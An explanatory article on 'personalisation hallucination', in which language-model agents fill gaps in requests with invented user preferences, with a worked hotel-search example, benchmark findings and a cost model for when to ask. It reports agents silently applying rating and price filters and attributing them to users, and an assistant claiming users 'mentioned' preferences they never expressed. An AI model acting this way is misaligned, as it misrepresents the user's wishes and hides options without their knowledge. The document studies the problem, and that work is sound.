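# Personalisation hallucination: when language-model agents invent their users' preferences

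## What it means for an agent to invent a preference

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model acts for a user by calling other programs or operating apps. People use such agents to book travel, order food, shop and search. Their requests seldom include every detail the agent needs, so it has to fill some in. Personalisation hallucination is the tendency to fill those gaps with preferences that the evidence does not support, and to act on them or assert them as if they were the user's own. A typical case is a shopping agent that hides everything rated below four stars from a user who has never shown interest in ratings. Most of the research on the problem dates from 2026 and uses several overlapping names for it.

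### From a request to a tool call

An agent acts outside the conversation by writing a tool call, a structured request that names one function and supplies values for it. The developer describes each function to the model beforehand, giving its name, purpose and parameters. A parameter is a named slot, such as a price ceiling, and the value that fills it is the argument. Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, write a call as (id, {(k, v)}), where id identifies the function and each parameter k receives a value v. Ordinary software then runs the call and returns the result to the model, which makes another call or replies to the user.

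Some parameters are required, and the call fails without them. A flight search, for example, cannot run without a destination. When a required value is missing, the agent must infer it, ask for it or make it up. The agent can leave optional parameters empty, and the program will ignore them or apply a preset value. An agent that invents a preference for an optional parameter therefore narrows the user's choices without needing to.

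Function descriptions sometimes prompt the agent to use personal details about the user. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on food delivery, in-store purchases and travel booking. The description of its delivery-order function includes an instruction to determine the user's dietary restrictions and reflect them in the order. An agent with no record of any restrictions has to ask, leave the matter open or guess.

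Yoon and colleagues distinguish arguments that specify what to do from arguments that specify how. A destination or date changes with every request, but a price range or flight class tends to stay the same across a person's bookings, so past behaviour can inform it. Preferences can also affect a task without having an argument of their own. In one example from *Towards Preference Following in Tool Calling Language Agents* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the agent retrieves a list of drinks with their product codes and then orders one by its code. The user's liking for coffee appears in the order only as an opaque code, which would look the same if the agent had invented the preference.

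The agent learns about the user from the history, which is the record of what the user said and did earlier, as far as the agent can see it. What the agent can see varies between benchmarks. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives it a complete log of 3,051 past events in plain language. VitaBench 2.0 mixes old conversations with records of browsing, ordering, reviewing and searching, and deliberately includes irrelevant and misleading entries. When its memory module is on, the agent can't see the history directly and works only from what the memory holds, either notes that the agent keeps itself or stored records that a search retrieves. An agent may therefore lack a fact because nobody recorded it, because the memory dropped it, or because the agent never looked it up.

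### A hotel search

The following example is illustrative and leaves out dates and other details that a real search would need. A user asks for a hotel near the airport. The history contains three hotel bookings, at $90, $140 and $210 a night, and the user has never set a rating filter. The agent makes this call:

`search_hotels(near="airport", min_rating=4.5, max_price=150)`

Each argument has a provenance, a record of where its value came from. The user may have stated the value, or the agent may have asked for it, inferred it from the history, or assumed it.

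| Argument | Provenance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| `near="airport"` | Stated | The user's own request |
| `min_rating=4.5` | Assumed | None: no rating filter and no remark about ratings |
| `max_price=150` | Assumed, though it resembles an inference | Three prices, one of them well above 150 |

The price limit is the more instructive of the two assumptions. The three bookings average about $147, so an agent could arrive at 150 by rounding, and the number would then have a real connection to the history. But a limit of $150 would have excluded a hotel that this user actually chose. Even a limit of $210, the most the user has paid so far, would go too far, since they might be willing to pay more. The agent has turned a record of what the user has spent into a rule about what they will accept. Both `min_rating` and `max_price` are optional in this example, so the agent could have left them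 out and shown more hotels.

### What counts as fabricated

A fabricated preference is one that the agent treats as the user's own without support from the evidence it has. Such a preference can still be correct. Suppose the user in the example privately refuses to stay anywhere rated below 4.5. The filter then happens to fit, but the agent had no grounds for it and would have applied the same filter to another user with the same three bookings who cares only about price. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) applies this rule to claims about users. A claim that goes beyond the facts a user has revealed counts against the model even if it matches the user's hidden profile, because a deployed system has no access to that profile.

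For a single booking, users care about the result, and a correct guess does them no harm. But defining an invented preference as a false one requires somebody who knows the truth, and outside a benchmark with a scripted user there is often no such person. Many people have no minimum hotel rating until they have to enter one in a form. A developer can at least record and inspect the evidence that the agent had when it made the call.

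A value can be supported by the evidence even if it never appears in the user's history, and appearing there is not enough to make it supported. Yoon and colleagues describe a user who books a cheap restaurant, visits a free attraction and rents a compact car. This user has never booked a flight through the agent, so "economy" appears nowhere in the history, but the three choices make economy class a sound inference. The inference could still be wrong, since some people save on dinner to spend on legroom. It is sound because it rests on this user's behaviour and because this kind of thrift tends to carry over from one purchase to another.

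Conversely, a value can have a clear source in the history and still lack support. *PersEvalBench* (2026), a test of models that grade personalised answers, includes a parent who is planning a child's birthday and says that budget is not a concern. The parent once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas. An assistant that concludes from this real event that the parent wants to save money contradicts what the parent has just said. Past values also fail to settle details specific to the present occasion. In an example from Ning and colleagues, a user wants a table tomorrow at "my usual restaurant". The restaurant is an inferable detail because old reservations identify it, but the party size is an ask-only detail that the user has to supply, since no number of past bookings can establish how many people are coming tomorrow.

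Evidence for a preference can be stronger or weaker, and no study has found a natural threshold that separates supported preferences from invented ones, so benchmark designers set their own. Yoon and colleagues require that more past calls support a preference than contradict it. Ning and colleagues require a dominant pattern or an explicit fact, and where the evidence was weak or mixed, they revised the user's data until it pointed clearly one way. Real histories are not revised like this. In practice, an agent will probably see records more like three hotel bookings at three different prices, and reasonable people could disagree about which inferences those records support.

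### Five ways to fill a gap

A sound inference fills the gap with a value that the user's history supports. If the hotel user had ticked "free cancellation" on all three earlier bookings, the agent could reasonably tick it again, and asking would only waste the user's time.

An agent that lacks such evidence can still use a disclosed default. It might search with a minimum rating of 4, tell the user that it chose the limit itself, and offer to remove it. The 4 is a generic default that suits a typical user, and the agent has no more evidence that this user wants it than it had for the 4.5 in the example. But the agent does not present it as the user's preference, and the user can correct it.

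In a silent default, the agent makes no decision. Ning and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to book a round trip but was given no dates. The agent never treated the dates as an open question, and it booked the trip for the wrong days because it left the app's pre-filled dates unchanged. In such a run the agent attributes no wish to the user, which is a reason to distinguish silent defaults from fabrication.

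An agent fabricates a preference when it supplies a value itself and attributes it to the user. *Persona2Web* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) describes a web agent that applied the filter "4 stars and up" as if it had come from the user's browsing history, which contained no such preference. The paper reports that these errors often involve rating or price thresholds, where the agent assumes that people want higher ratings or lower prices. Agents can also fabricate preferences in conversation. *Cold-start* personalisation means serving a user about whom the system knows nothing yet. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a transcript in which a baseline assistant, meant to discover preferences by asking, began its questions with "You mentioned" and then named preferences the user had never expressed, such as one for auditory repetition.

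Finally, an agent can apply a real preference where it does not belong. A user in PersEvalBench refuses to see tribute acts and attends only concerts by the original artists, and the assistant applies this rule to the choice of a restaurant for their parents' anniversary. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) calls such behaviour "over-personalization", and one of its examples is a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's earlier interest in facial aesthetic surgery. In these cases the agent has good evidence for the preference but misjudges its relevance. Models may find it easier to judge relevance than to act on that judgment. *PairPref* (2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations, and models often picked the appropriate reply from a set of options but applied the preference in both situations when they wrote the answers themselves.

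Misapplication comes close to fabrication when the preference is real but the agent invents its strength. PersEvalBench includes a user with severe social anxiety who needs private one-on-one sessions and once added that she prefers female practitioners "if possible". If an assistant urgently searching for a dermatologist makes the practitioner's sex its main criterion, it has treated a mild preference as a rule. Tool calls make this mistake easy because search filters usually have no setting for "if possible" and remove every option that doesn't match.

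Identifying which of the five has happened requires the history, the agent's reasoning and whatever the agent told the user, as well as the call itself. `min_rating=4.5` would be a sound inference for a user who always sets that filter, and a disclosed default if the agent explained it. It would be a silent default if the search form started at 4.5, and a fabrication if the agent attributed it to the user without evidence. It could also be a real preference that the user has for family holidays but that doesn't apply to six hours of sleep before an early flight.

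### The names in use

The label "preference hallucination" appeared in February 2025, when Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) used it in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* for one of four types of chatbot error. Each of their test conversations contains a real preference, such as a dislike of jazz, and a later question to which a generic answer would probably violate it. A reply counts as preference hallucination only if it both makes up or misattributes a preference and violates the true one. This definition is narrower than one based on evidence, because it excludes replies that invent a preference without violating the true one. Chen, Lu and colleagues later applied the label to tool parameters in their APOLLO benchmark, for agents that fabricate a preference when the history contains a real one.

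Sun, Zhang and Sheng use "over-inference" to mean the share of all claims about a user that rest on stereotype or no evidence. It measures what a model writes about people, whether or not the model acts on it. Ning and colleagues use "silent guess" for when an agent recognises that a detail is open, then picks a value without asking or saying so. If the agent then treats that value as a firm requirement, the guess has become a fabricated preference in practice, whatever the agent called it in its reasoning.

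The phrase "personalization hallucination" appears in the error analysis of Persona2Web, dated 19 February 2026. Kim and colleagues define it as fabricating user information without accessing the relevant history, so it applies when the history contained the answer but the agent did not look. In the error analysis of VitaBench 2.0, Chen and colleagues report closely related behaviour, in which agents fell back on high-rated or popular items, but they discuss preference-related errors and do not use the phrase. Persona2Web is the earliest known source for the exact wording. It is uncertain whether Kim and colleagues coined it, because very similar labels were already in use.

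One of those labels, "personalization-induced hallucination", refers to false answers about the world rather than invented preferences. Sun, Zhan and colleagues introduced it in *When Personalization Misleads* (January 2026). An answer qualifies if the model gets a question right without the user's history and wrong with it. The history may be accurate, but it pulls the model towards what the user has said before and away from the facts. Their test set, PFQABench, has 1,000 examples from 500 users. Half are questions that require the history, and half are factual questions that the history should not affect. They also ran a simulation in which small language models played learners and asked larger models factual questions. The learners' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the larger model had the user's history. No people took part, so the size of the effect on human learners is unknown.

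## Why a sensible-looking guess can still harm the user

Suppose that 40 hotels near the airport have a room available, and the agent's two invented filters, a minimum rating of 4.5 and a price limit of $150, leave five. One of the other 35 has a rating of 4.3 and costs $165 a night. The user would have chosen it from the full list because it runs a shuttle at five in the morning. It fails both filters, so the user would not see it even if they suspected the price limit and raised it to $200.

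The user has little reason to suspect a problem, because the five remaining hotels are cheap and well reviewed. The user may book one and be fairly pleased with it, but can't compare it with a hotel they never saw.

The developer's logs don't reveal the loss either. They show a valid call, a list of results and a completed booking, just as they would if the user had set both filters. Ning and colleagues could tell completed actions from correct ones in iPrefBench because they had written down in advance what the user wanted. The best agent scored 91.6% on actions but finished only 47.7% of tasks correctly. With a real log, somebody would have to repeat the search without the filters and ask the user to choose again to find the missing hotel. Meanwhile, the booking is added to the history as another stay under $150, so the agent's next guess at a price limit will seem better supported than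 the first.

### What the user loses

The most direct harm is that the user loses options, and how much this matters varies a great deal. If the user would have liked the best of the five hotels almost as much as the one with the shuttle, the filters did little harm and saved them some reading. If they have a flight at half past six and none of the five can get them to the terminal, the filters have spoiled the trip. The agent can't tell which case it is facing from the ratings and prices alone.

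Attributing the filters to the user does further damage, because an agent can drop its own assumptions when they get in the way but should not drop a user's requirements. If the only rooms under $150 are 40 minutes from the terminal, an agent that has recorded the limit as its own guess can relax it, while one that has recorded it as the user's will book the distant room or report that nothing suitable exists. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Users' messages rank above the company's weaker default guidelines, while the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority. An agent that mistakes its guess for a user's wish therefore gives that guess enough authority to override those guidelines. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the October 2026 revision left the ranking essentially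 unchanged.

The user also loses a chance to correct the agent, and sometimes a chance to find out what they want. An article in Fortune (2021) points out that shoppers are unlikely to know how much extra they would pay for a somewhat nicer toaster until they are choosing one. They construct the preference while deciding, so beforehand there is nothing to predict. Some search tools make use of this. *Increasing user decision accuracy using suggestions* describes example critiquing, in which the tool shows people examples and they volunteer their preferences by criticising them. A good example prompts people to express a wish they had not mentioned. The $165 hotel would have been a good example, because seeing it might have made the user realise that an early shuttle was worth another $15, but the filter removed it.

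The last harm falls on users as a group. If the same default suits 70% of 10,000 users, it fails the other 3,000, all in the same direction, whereas mistakes by 3,000 separate human travel agents would be scattered. Over time, a shared default could move bookings towards the same few highly rated hotels and make people's choices look more alike than their preferences are. A benchmark that scores one user at a time can't test this prediction.

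Some evidence suggests that the right tool calls differ between people. For *UserToolBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built ten user profiles from anonymised records of real interactions and used each profile to generate reference tool calls. In one example, a user asks for a hotel near an airport without giving a budget or a preferred style of service, and the reference call takes both from that user's stable preferences. Among profiles with the same tools available, 99% of the complete call sequences were unique. This figure probably overstates the effect of preferences alone, because the simulated users also phrased their own requests and could ask for different things. Yoon and colleagues' benchmark, by design, includes only preferences for which no single default would suit everyone.

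### When to ask and when to proceed

None of this means that an agent should ask about everything. Whether a question is worth asking depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that the default fits this user, L the cost to the user if it doesn't, and c the cost of answering a question. A silent guess goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)L. The agent should act silently only if

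(1 − p)L < c.

Minutes are a convenient unit for both quantities. If the user notices the mistake, L is the time they spend searching again, cancelling and rebooking. If they never notice it, L is the time they would have given up to avoid the worse hotel. The following values are illustrative.

| What the agent does with its guess | p | L (minutes) | (1 − p)L | c (minutes) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
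| Hides hotels, on weak evidence | 0.7 | 20 | 6 | 0.5 | Ask |
| Only sorts the list | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Proceed |
| Hides hotels, on strong evidence | 0.98 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Proceed |

The first two rows contain the same guess about the same user. Sorting by rating pushes the 4.3 hotel down the list, where the user can still find it, so a wrong guess means a minute of extra scrolling. The rule gives the minimum confidence for acting without asking, p > 1 − c/L, which is 97.5% when the guess hides hotels and 50% when it only sorts them. A default that suits most people therefore meets the threshold for sorting but falls well short of the one for filtering.

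An agent that guesses several details in one call is more likely to get at least one wrong. If it guesses three details and each guess has a 0.7 chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. This assumes that the guesses are independent. If people who want a high rating also tend to want free cancellation, the guesses will be right or wrong together more often, and the chance that all three are right can be as high as 70%. If the guesses are independent and the user loses 20 minutes whenever at least one is wrong, the expected loss is about 13 minutes. Answering one question that covers all three details might take the user a minute.

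The agent can also search without the filters. If reading the full list of 40 hotels takes three minutes longer than reading a list of five, an open search wastes half as much of the user's time as the silent filter, which wastes six minutes on average. Asking the user about ratings first takes only half a minute, but a user who replies that they have no minimum will still have to read the long list.

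The rule's weak point is p, the agent's estimate of how likely its default is to fit the user. An agent that wrongly sets p at 98% will follow the rule exactly and still hide the hotel. The rule helps only if the agent's confidence roughly matches how often it is right. An agent that never noticed the user had left a detail open will not apply the rule at all.

### Horvitz's principles

This reasoning is much older than language-model agents. Horvitz (1999) set it out in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, where "mixed-initiative" means that the software and the user can each take the next step. His test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that read an incoming email, estimated whether the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

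Horvitz compares the expected utility of acting and not acting. Write G for the user having a particular goal, A for taking the action, ¬ for "not", and p for the probability of the goal given the evidence. Each u is the value of one outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- acting: p·u(A,G) + (1 − p)·u(A,¬G)
- not acting: p·u(¬A,G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A,¬G)

Plotted against p, these are two straight lines, and they cross at a threshold p\*. Above it the system should act, and below it the system should hold back. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p gives

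p\* = h / (h + b),

where h = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) is the harm of an unwanted action and b = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G) is the benefit of a wanted one. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the system should be 90% sure before it acts.

Horvitz then adds the option of asking. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action but is worth less than doing what the user wanted. The line for asking therefore usually crosses the lines for acting and doing nothing at different points, which creates two thresholds. The system does nothing at low probabilities, asks in the middle range, and acts at high probabilities. The rule (1 − p)L < c is a simplified form of the upper threshold. It follows if a correct silent action has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of L, and a question has a loss of c whatever the answer.

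The thresholds change with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted interruption is worse when the user is deep in another task, and that doing nothing is worse when a user who wants help is in a hurry. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. His twelve principles include resolving key uncertainties through dialogue while considering how much it would bother the user, minimising the harm from poor guesses, and doing less, but doing it correctly, when uncertain. When LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened a view of the relevant week and let the user pick. The equivalent for a hotel agent is to leave the rating filter empty.

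LookOut differs from a booking agent in three ways. Horvitz's probability concerns whether the user wants a service at all, whereas a booking agent has to choose among many values for each argument. LookOut also estimated p explicitly, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails and updated as it watched the user work. A language model can write `min_rating=4.5` into a call without estimating any probability. Finally, LookOut showed its guesses in an appointment form that the user could edit before saving, which kept L low even when p was poor.

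### The case for guessing

People delegate a task because they don't want to think about its details. A hotel search with a dozen optional parameters could produce a dozen questions. At half a minute each, they would take six minutes, the same as the expected loss from the bad filter in the example. Questions may also do more harm as they accumulate. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Model Spec that frequently asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. Once that happens, answering still takes the user's time but gives the agent no useful information.

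There is also a statistical case for defaults. If an agent knows only which population a user belongs to, the most common preference in that population is more likely to be right than any other single guess. Declining to guess isn't neutral either, since an unfiltered list still has an order, which a booking site may have chosen for its own benefit. Asking the user may not produce better information. If people form their price limits while choosing, a user asked for one in advance may invent a number, just as the agent would have.

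Most searches are also easy to repeat. A user who dislikes the five hotels can ask for more and hasn't spent any money yet. Yoon and colleagues compare an agent that infers preferences with minimal intervention to a recommender system, and people use recommender systems every day without expecting to be questioned first.

Questions do burden the user, and the rule already accounts for this as c. That burden is a reason to ask fewer and better questions. One question can cover three details, and a detail that only affects the sort order needs no question. But the burden doesn't justify silently filtering results by a guessed preference when a wrong guess would do serious harm.

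The statistical argument is right that population data can help an agent estimate what a user wants, but the agent must still choose how to act on that estimate. Suppose seven in ten users would never book a hotel rated below 4.5. A 4.5 filter suits those seven. Sorting by rating uses the same population data and suits them nearly as well, because their hotels come first, and it leaves the other three users their options. A filter that is too loose adds some hotels to scroll past, while one that is too strict can remove the right hotel, so even an agent that must set a filter should set it well below the typical preference.

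People sometimes construct their preferences on the spot, which is at least as much a reason to doubt an agent's guess as to doubt a user's answer to a question. If the user has no price limit yet, the agent can't have inferred one. The agent would do better to show a few different hotels, including one slightly above the usual price, and let the user react.

### What disclosure and reversibility repair

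Users can undo a search filter only if they know about it. The user in the example could have removed both filters in seconds, but didn't know they existed. A filter that is harmless during the search can also determine a non-refundable purchase if the agent has permission to book and searches, chooses and pays in one run.

The agent could disclose the filter by adding a line such as "I only looked at hotels rated 4.5 or higher and under $150; shall I widen the search?" Suppose that the line takes 0.1 minutes to read, and that a user who notices a wrong filter needs one minute to fix it. If users always notice, the expected time lost is 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 minutes, slightly better than the half-minute question. If one user in ten misses the line, and so still loses 20 minutes when the filter is wrong, the expected loss rises to about 0.97 minutes. That is far below the six minutes for a silent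 filter but nearly twice the time lost by asking. With these numbers, disclosure beats a question only if more than 98% of users notice a filter that is wrong for them. An agent will do much worse if it buries the notice in a long summary or gives it after the booking.

If the agent only stops describing the filter as the user's wish, it removes the false attribution and makes the limit easier to relax later, but the 35 hotels stay hidden. The hardest harm to repair is that a shared default steers a large group of users towards the same typical hotels, because many people leave a default alone even when they can see it. Sorting the hotels instead of filtering them weakens this effect but does not end it.

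These measures address most of the worry about guessing a preference in a search. An agent that sorts results by a typical preference, tells the user so before any payment, and keeps the assumption out of the user's profile has done little wrong, even if it guessed badly. The measures are less adequate when the agent makes the final choice itself, because the user may then never look at the results.

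### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the new framework and wants its models to understand what people intend and value rather than follow instructions literally. That encourages a model to fill in unstated wishes, but the document also sets limits. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. The person in this example had expressed the wish, and a guess with no such basis would seem to need at least as much openness.

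A passage that thezvi quotes from the new version deals with prediction more directly. The model may consider what a user would want after further thought, and may raise it with them, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A price limit extrapolated from three past bookings is such a prediction.

OpenAI also wants its models to avoid needless questions. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model should draw on its memory so that users don't have to repeat themselves. If someone who runs three restaurants asks for a marketing plan, it should reuse the names from earlier conversations. In another example, which thezvi reproduces, a user wants chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant for under $20, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should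 find a restaurant, then ask whether to add a note about the allergy before it orders. OpenAI marks two replies as bad, one that ignores the allergy and one that adds the note without asking. Thezvi objects that many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. A rating filter is one such case, because the stakes are modest and most users would not mind it.

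In the October 2025 version, OpenAI gave more explicit advice on guessing. When a user's intent was unclear, the model was to give a robust answer or a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. Agents were to err on the side of caution and minimise irreversible costs. OpenAI also told the model to assume that users have preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. An agent could interpret this as permission to filter out low-rated hotels, although OpenAI added that such assumptions must never override what the user has stated or implied.

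An example in that version combines these instructions. A user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London without mentioning a budget or stopovers. The assistant chooses a default for each and discloses both in its plan, which includes a $4,000 spending limit and the sentence "I'll assume you prefer non-stop". It asks for corrections before it books anything. Clubic reports that the current version keeps the trip, the $4,000 cap and a 24-hour time limit.

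Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action, and thinks the latest revision has widened the difference.

These documents set out what developers want, which may differ from what their models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec partly a description and partly a target, and lists reasons why models fall short, including training that lags behind the text and situations that training never covered. Product design can enforce some of the norms however the model behaves. ChatGPT Wallet, announced in OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), lets an agent pay for purchases such as hotel rooms only after the user has reviewed the merchant, items, total and card and authorised the payment. This protects the user from a booking they didn't want, but it would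 not have helped the user in the hotel example, who would have seen one acceptable hotel at a fair price and approved it.

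## Tests in which the history holds the answer

Because real bookings rarely reveal what a user would have preferred, many researchers choose the preference themselves. For example, they might invent a user who always pays for flights by credit card, put the evidence somewhere in that user's history, and send the agent a request that doesn't mention payment. They then compare the agent's tool call with the one the evidence supports. Since the history contains the answer, an agent that supplies a different value has missed, misread or ignored the evidence.

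This design works well for measuring how often agents act on the evidence they have, but less well for identifying invention, because a wrong value can have several causes. An agent that pays by PayPal may have assumed that most people do, or it may have misread an old remark about PayPal, and the call looks the same either way. The design also leaves out users like the one in the earlier hotel example, who has no rating preference to find.

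### How often agents replace a real preference

The most direct count comes from APOLLO, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in July 2026. It has 2,192 samples built around 20 fictional users. In each sample, the agent receives a new request, eight tools and a history of several sessions, only one of which reveals the relevant preference. Preferences matter for 15 tools, which cover commuting, travel, entertainment and food. The irrelevant sessions draw on another 31 tools. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, drafted most of the material from hand-written examples, and people checked and corrected it.

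Some users state a preference outright. Others only reveal it, for instance by picking the credit card when an assistant lists the ways to pay. The request can also be indirect. The agent may read only that the user's calendar has reminded them to arrange a flight. The agent succeeds if its whole sequence of calls, including every argument, matches the reference.

GPT-4o had the best scores of the ten model configurations. It succeeded on 57% of samples when the context was 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and on 48% at 12,000. Across all lengths, it succeeded on 77% when the user had stated the preference and 32% when the user had only shown it. In histories of ten sessions, its accuracy was 54% when the preference appeared in the third session and 20% when it appeared in the ninth. Chen and colleagues suggest that a late session competes with the request for the model's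 attention. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 31% to 18% when the history contained several successive preferences on one topic and the agent had to follow the latest.

To find out why agents failed, the team randomly sampled 50 failed runs from each of four configurations, all with 8,000-token contexts, and gave each run one of four labels by hand. "Preference unawareness" means that the agent did not use the history, and either reported that the preference was missing or kept asking for it. "Preference hallucination" means that it filled an argument with a made-up preference instead of the real one. A "tool-related error" is unrelated to preferences, such as a wrong date or an unsuitable tool. In an "unhelpful response", the agent misunderstood the request and gave an irrelevant answer.

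Preference hallucination made up 48% of GPT-4o's failures and 38% of Qwen3-8B's. The models failed at different rates, so these percentages can't be used to compare how often it occurred across all tasks. GPT-4o failed 50.7% of tasks, so preference hallucination accounted for failures on about 24% of all its tasks (0.507 × 0.48).

| Model | Tasks failed | Failures labelled hallucination | Share of all tasks |
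|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 48% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 38% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B with explicit reasoning | 54% | 40% | 22% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 71% | 36% | 26% |

GPT-4o therefore invented preferences about as often as the smaller models did, but they make up a larger share of its failures because the model made fewer other mistakes, especially with tools. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before it acted reduced its failures but left the mix of errors almost unchanged.

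Fifty failed runs are a small sample. GPT-4o hallucinated in 24 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 61% of failures, or 18% to 31% of all tasks. The differences between the models in the last column are well within that margin.

The agents also had to follow an unusual instruction to respond without asking the user any further questions. An agent that could not find the preference had to guess, leave the value out or report that it was missing, and a guess at least had a chance of matching the reference. The same models might therefore have invented less if they had been free to ask. An agent that admitted it lacked the information also scored zero, the same as one that made something up.

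Every user in APOLLO had a real preference relevant to the request, so the 24% estimates how often GPT-4o replaced a real preference with an invented one. Its rate could be higher for users who have no preference, because it would have no evidence against a generic default. The rate could be lower if a complete absence of evidence is easier to notice than one remark among ten sessions. The figure is also out of date. GPT-4o was released in 2024, the other three configurations use models from 2025, and even Qwen3-8B improved greatly once Chen and colleagues trained it on the task.

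### Preferences the agent never found

APOLLO's histories are short enough for a model to read in full. In Persona2Web, Kim and colleagues gave each of 50 fictional users about 2,000 log entries, covering a year of searches, visits, purchases, bookings and reviews. The agent can't read them all, so it has to query the log and work from the results. No entry states a preference outright, so the agent has to notice, for example, that the user keeps returning to the same site or buying hardcovers.

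The team wrote each request in three versions. The full version might name a medical booking site, an area and a female doctor. The second replaces the site's name with "my preferred website". The third also hides the other preferences, asking for doctors in the user's usual area who match their preferred provider gender. The agent can see from the masked wording that a preference exists and exactly what it has to look up, whereas APOLLO's requests require it to notice the gap itself.

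The agents worked on live websites, where they could fail for reasons unrelated to the user. The three best models averaged a 23.8% success rate even when the request contained every detail. The rate fell to 16.3% when the request left out the website, and to 7.8% when it left out the user's preferences as well. To separate the causes of failure, Kim and colleagues had a judge model, GPT-5-mini, score how well the agents retrieved preferences and how well they used them. An agent gets half the points for a preference if its queries brought up the right value, and the other half if it then applied that value or tried to.

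Agents had trouble both extracting preferences from the log and applying them. When GPT-4.1 received a written profile of the user instead of the log, its success rate in one setup rose from 13% to 27%, so extraction accounted for much of the difficulty. Agents also sometimes failed to use details they already had. One agent shopping for an external drive applied the right capacity and port but not the $120 budget.

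Kim and colleagues also ran the masked requests with no history, the condition most relevant to invention. They used the same five models in two agent frameworks, AgentOccam and Browser-Use, which connect a model to a browser. No run succeeded in either framework. The AgentOccam agents filled in the missing values with random or generic ones and carried on, while the Browser-Use agents asked for clarification and stopped. Whether an agent guesses therefore depends on the software around the model as well as on the model. On the score for completing the task regardless of personalisation, OpenAI's o3 model got 0.50 in AgentOccam and 0.28 in Browser-Use, so a developer who tracked only that score would have preferred the framework whose agents guessed.

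The error analysis sorts failures of personalisation into four types: repeated, fruitless queries to the log, personalisation hallucination, failure to retrieve the right records, and failure to use them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in AgentOccam, retrieval failures made up nearly half of all failures, and hallucination was the least common type. That reverses the order in APOLLO, perhaps partly because a log of 2,000 entries gives an agent far more chances to miss something.

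The published logs suggest another reason, which is that the types overlap. The "4 stars and up" filter mentioned earlier comes from a request for monitors that met the user's preferred review threshold. The agent queried the log and noted that it found no explicit threshold. Nine steps later it reasoned that the user "likely wants well-reviewed products" and clicked the filter. The filter was a guess, and if the log did contain a threshold, the run was also a retrieval failure.

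A second log, which Kim and colleagues use to illustrate repeated queries, contains what looks like another invented preference. The user wanted cruise excursions within their usual budget. After several attempts, the agent found signs that they normally spent $30 to $70 a person. It then decided to filter for prices of $50 to $99.99 and of $100 or more, to cover "mid-range and slightly higher" prices. These filters hide every excursion under $50, although the user's range starts at $30, and include excursions at any price above $100. If each run is given only one label, invented values like these will go uncounted whenever another fault seems more prominent.

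### Too little inference and too much

An agent can sometimes infer a preference that the log never states. Yoon and colleagues built their benchmark, MPT, to vary how much the agent has to infer. They posted it in April 2026 and have since revised it. It has 4,695 test cases drawn from 459 histories, which average 15 sessions each. The same example illustrates all three of its categories. A user asks for a flight from London to Paris without specifying the class, and the reference answer is always economy.

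In Preference Recall, the user has flown economy several times, and the agent only has to repeat that choice. In Preference Induction, the user has flown economy once. A single booking could be an accident, so the agent has to check it against other evidence of thrift, such as a cheap restaurant. In Preference Transfer, as with the thrifty user described earlier, the history contains no flight class, and the agent has to infer economy from other purchases.

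Some requests come with a few turns of conversation that supply other details, such as the two cities. The "context-free" ones consist of a bare request like "Book a flight for my trip", so the score depends entirely on the details that the user left out. The score is F1, which combines two proportions. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's arguments that are right, and recall (R), in a different sense from the category's name, is the share of the right arguments that the agent supplied:

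F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If economy is the only correct argument and the agent supplies it along with two invented ones, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1. F1 is then 0.5, half what it would be without the invented arguments. The table gives context-free scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and what it could see | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, full history | 52.7 | 48.1 | 21.2 |
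| Claude Haiku 4.5, full history | 65.5 | 52.2 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5, five most similar past utterances | 32.2 | 39.3 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5, linked notes (A-MEM) | 61.4 | 58.5 | 19.6 |

GPT-5 did only moderately well even when it only had to repeat an established habit. Searching the history for the utterances most similar to the request worsened the results. A-MEM, which turns each exchange into a note and links related notes, helped in the first two categories but not in the third. Across five models, only the team's own memory method, PREFINE, did better than using the full history on Transfer.

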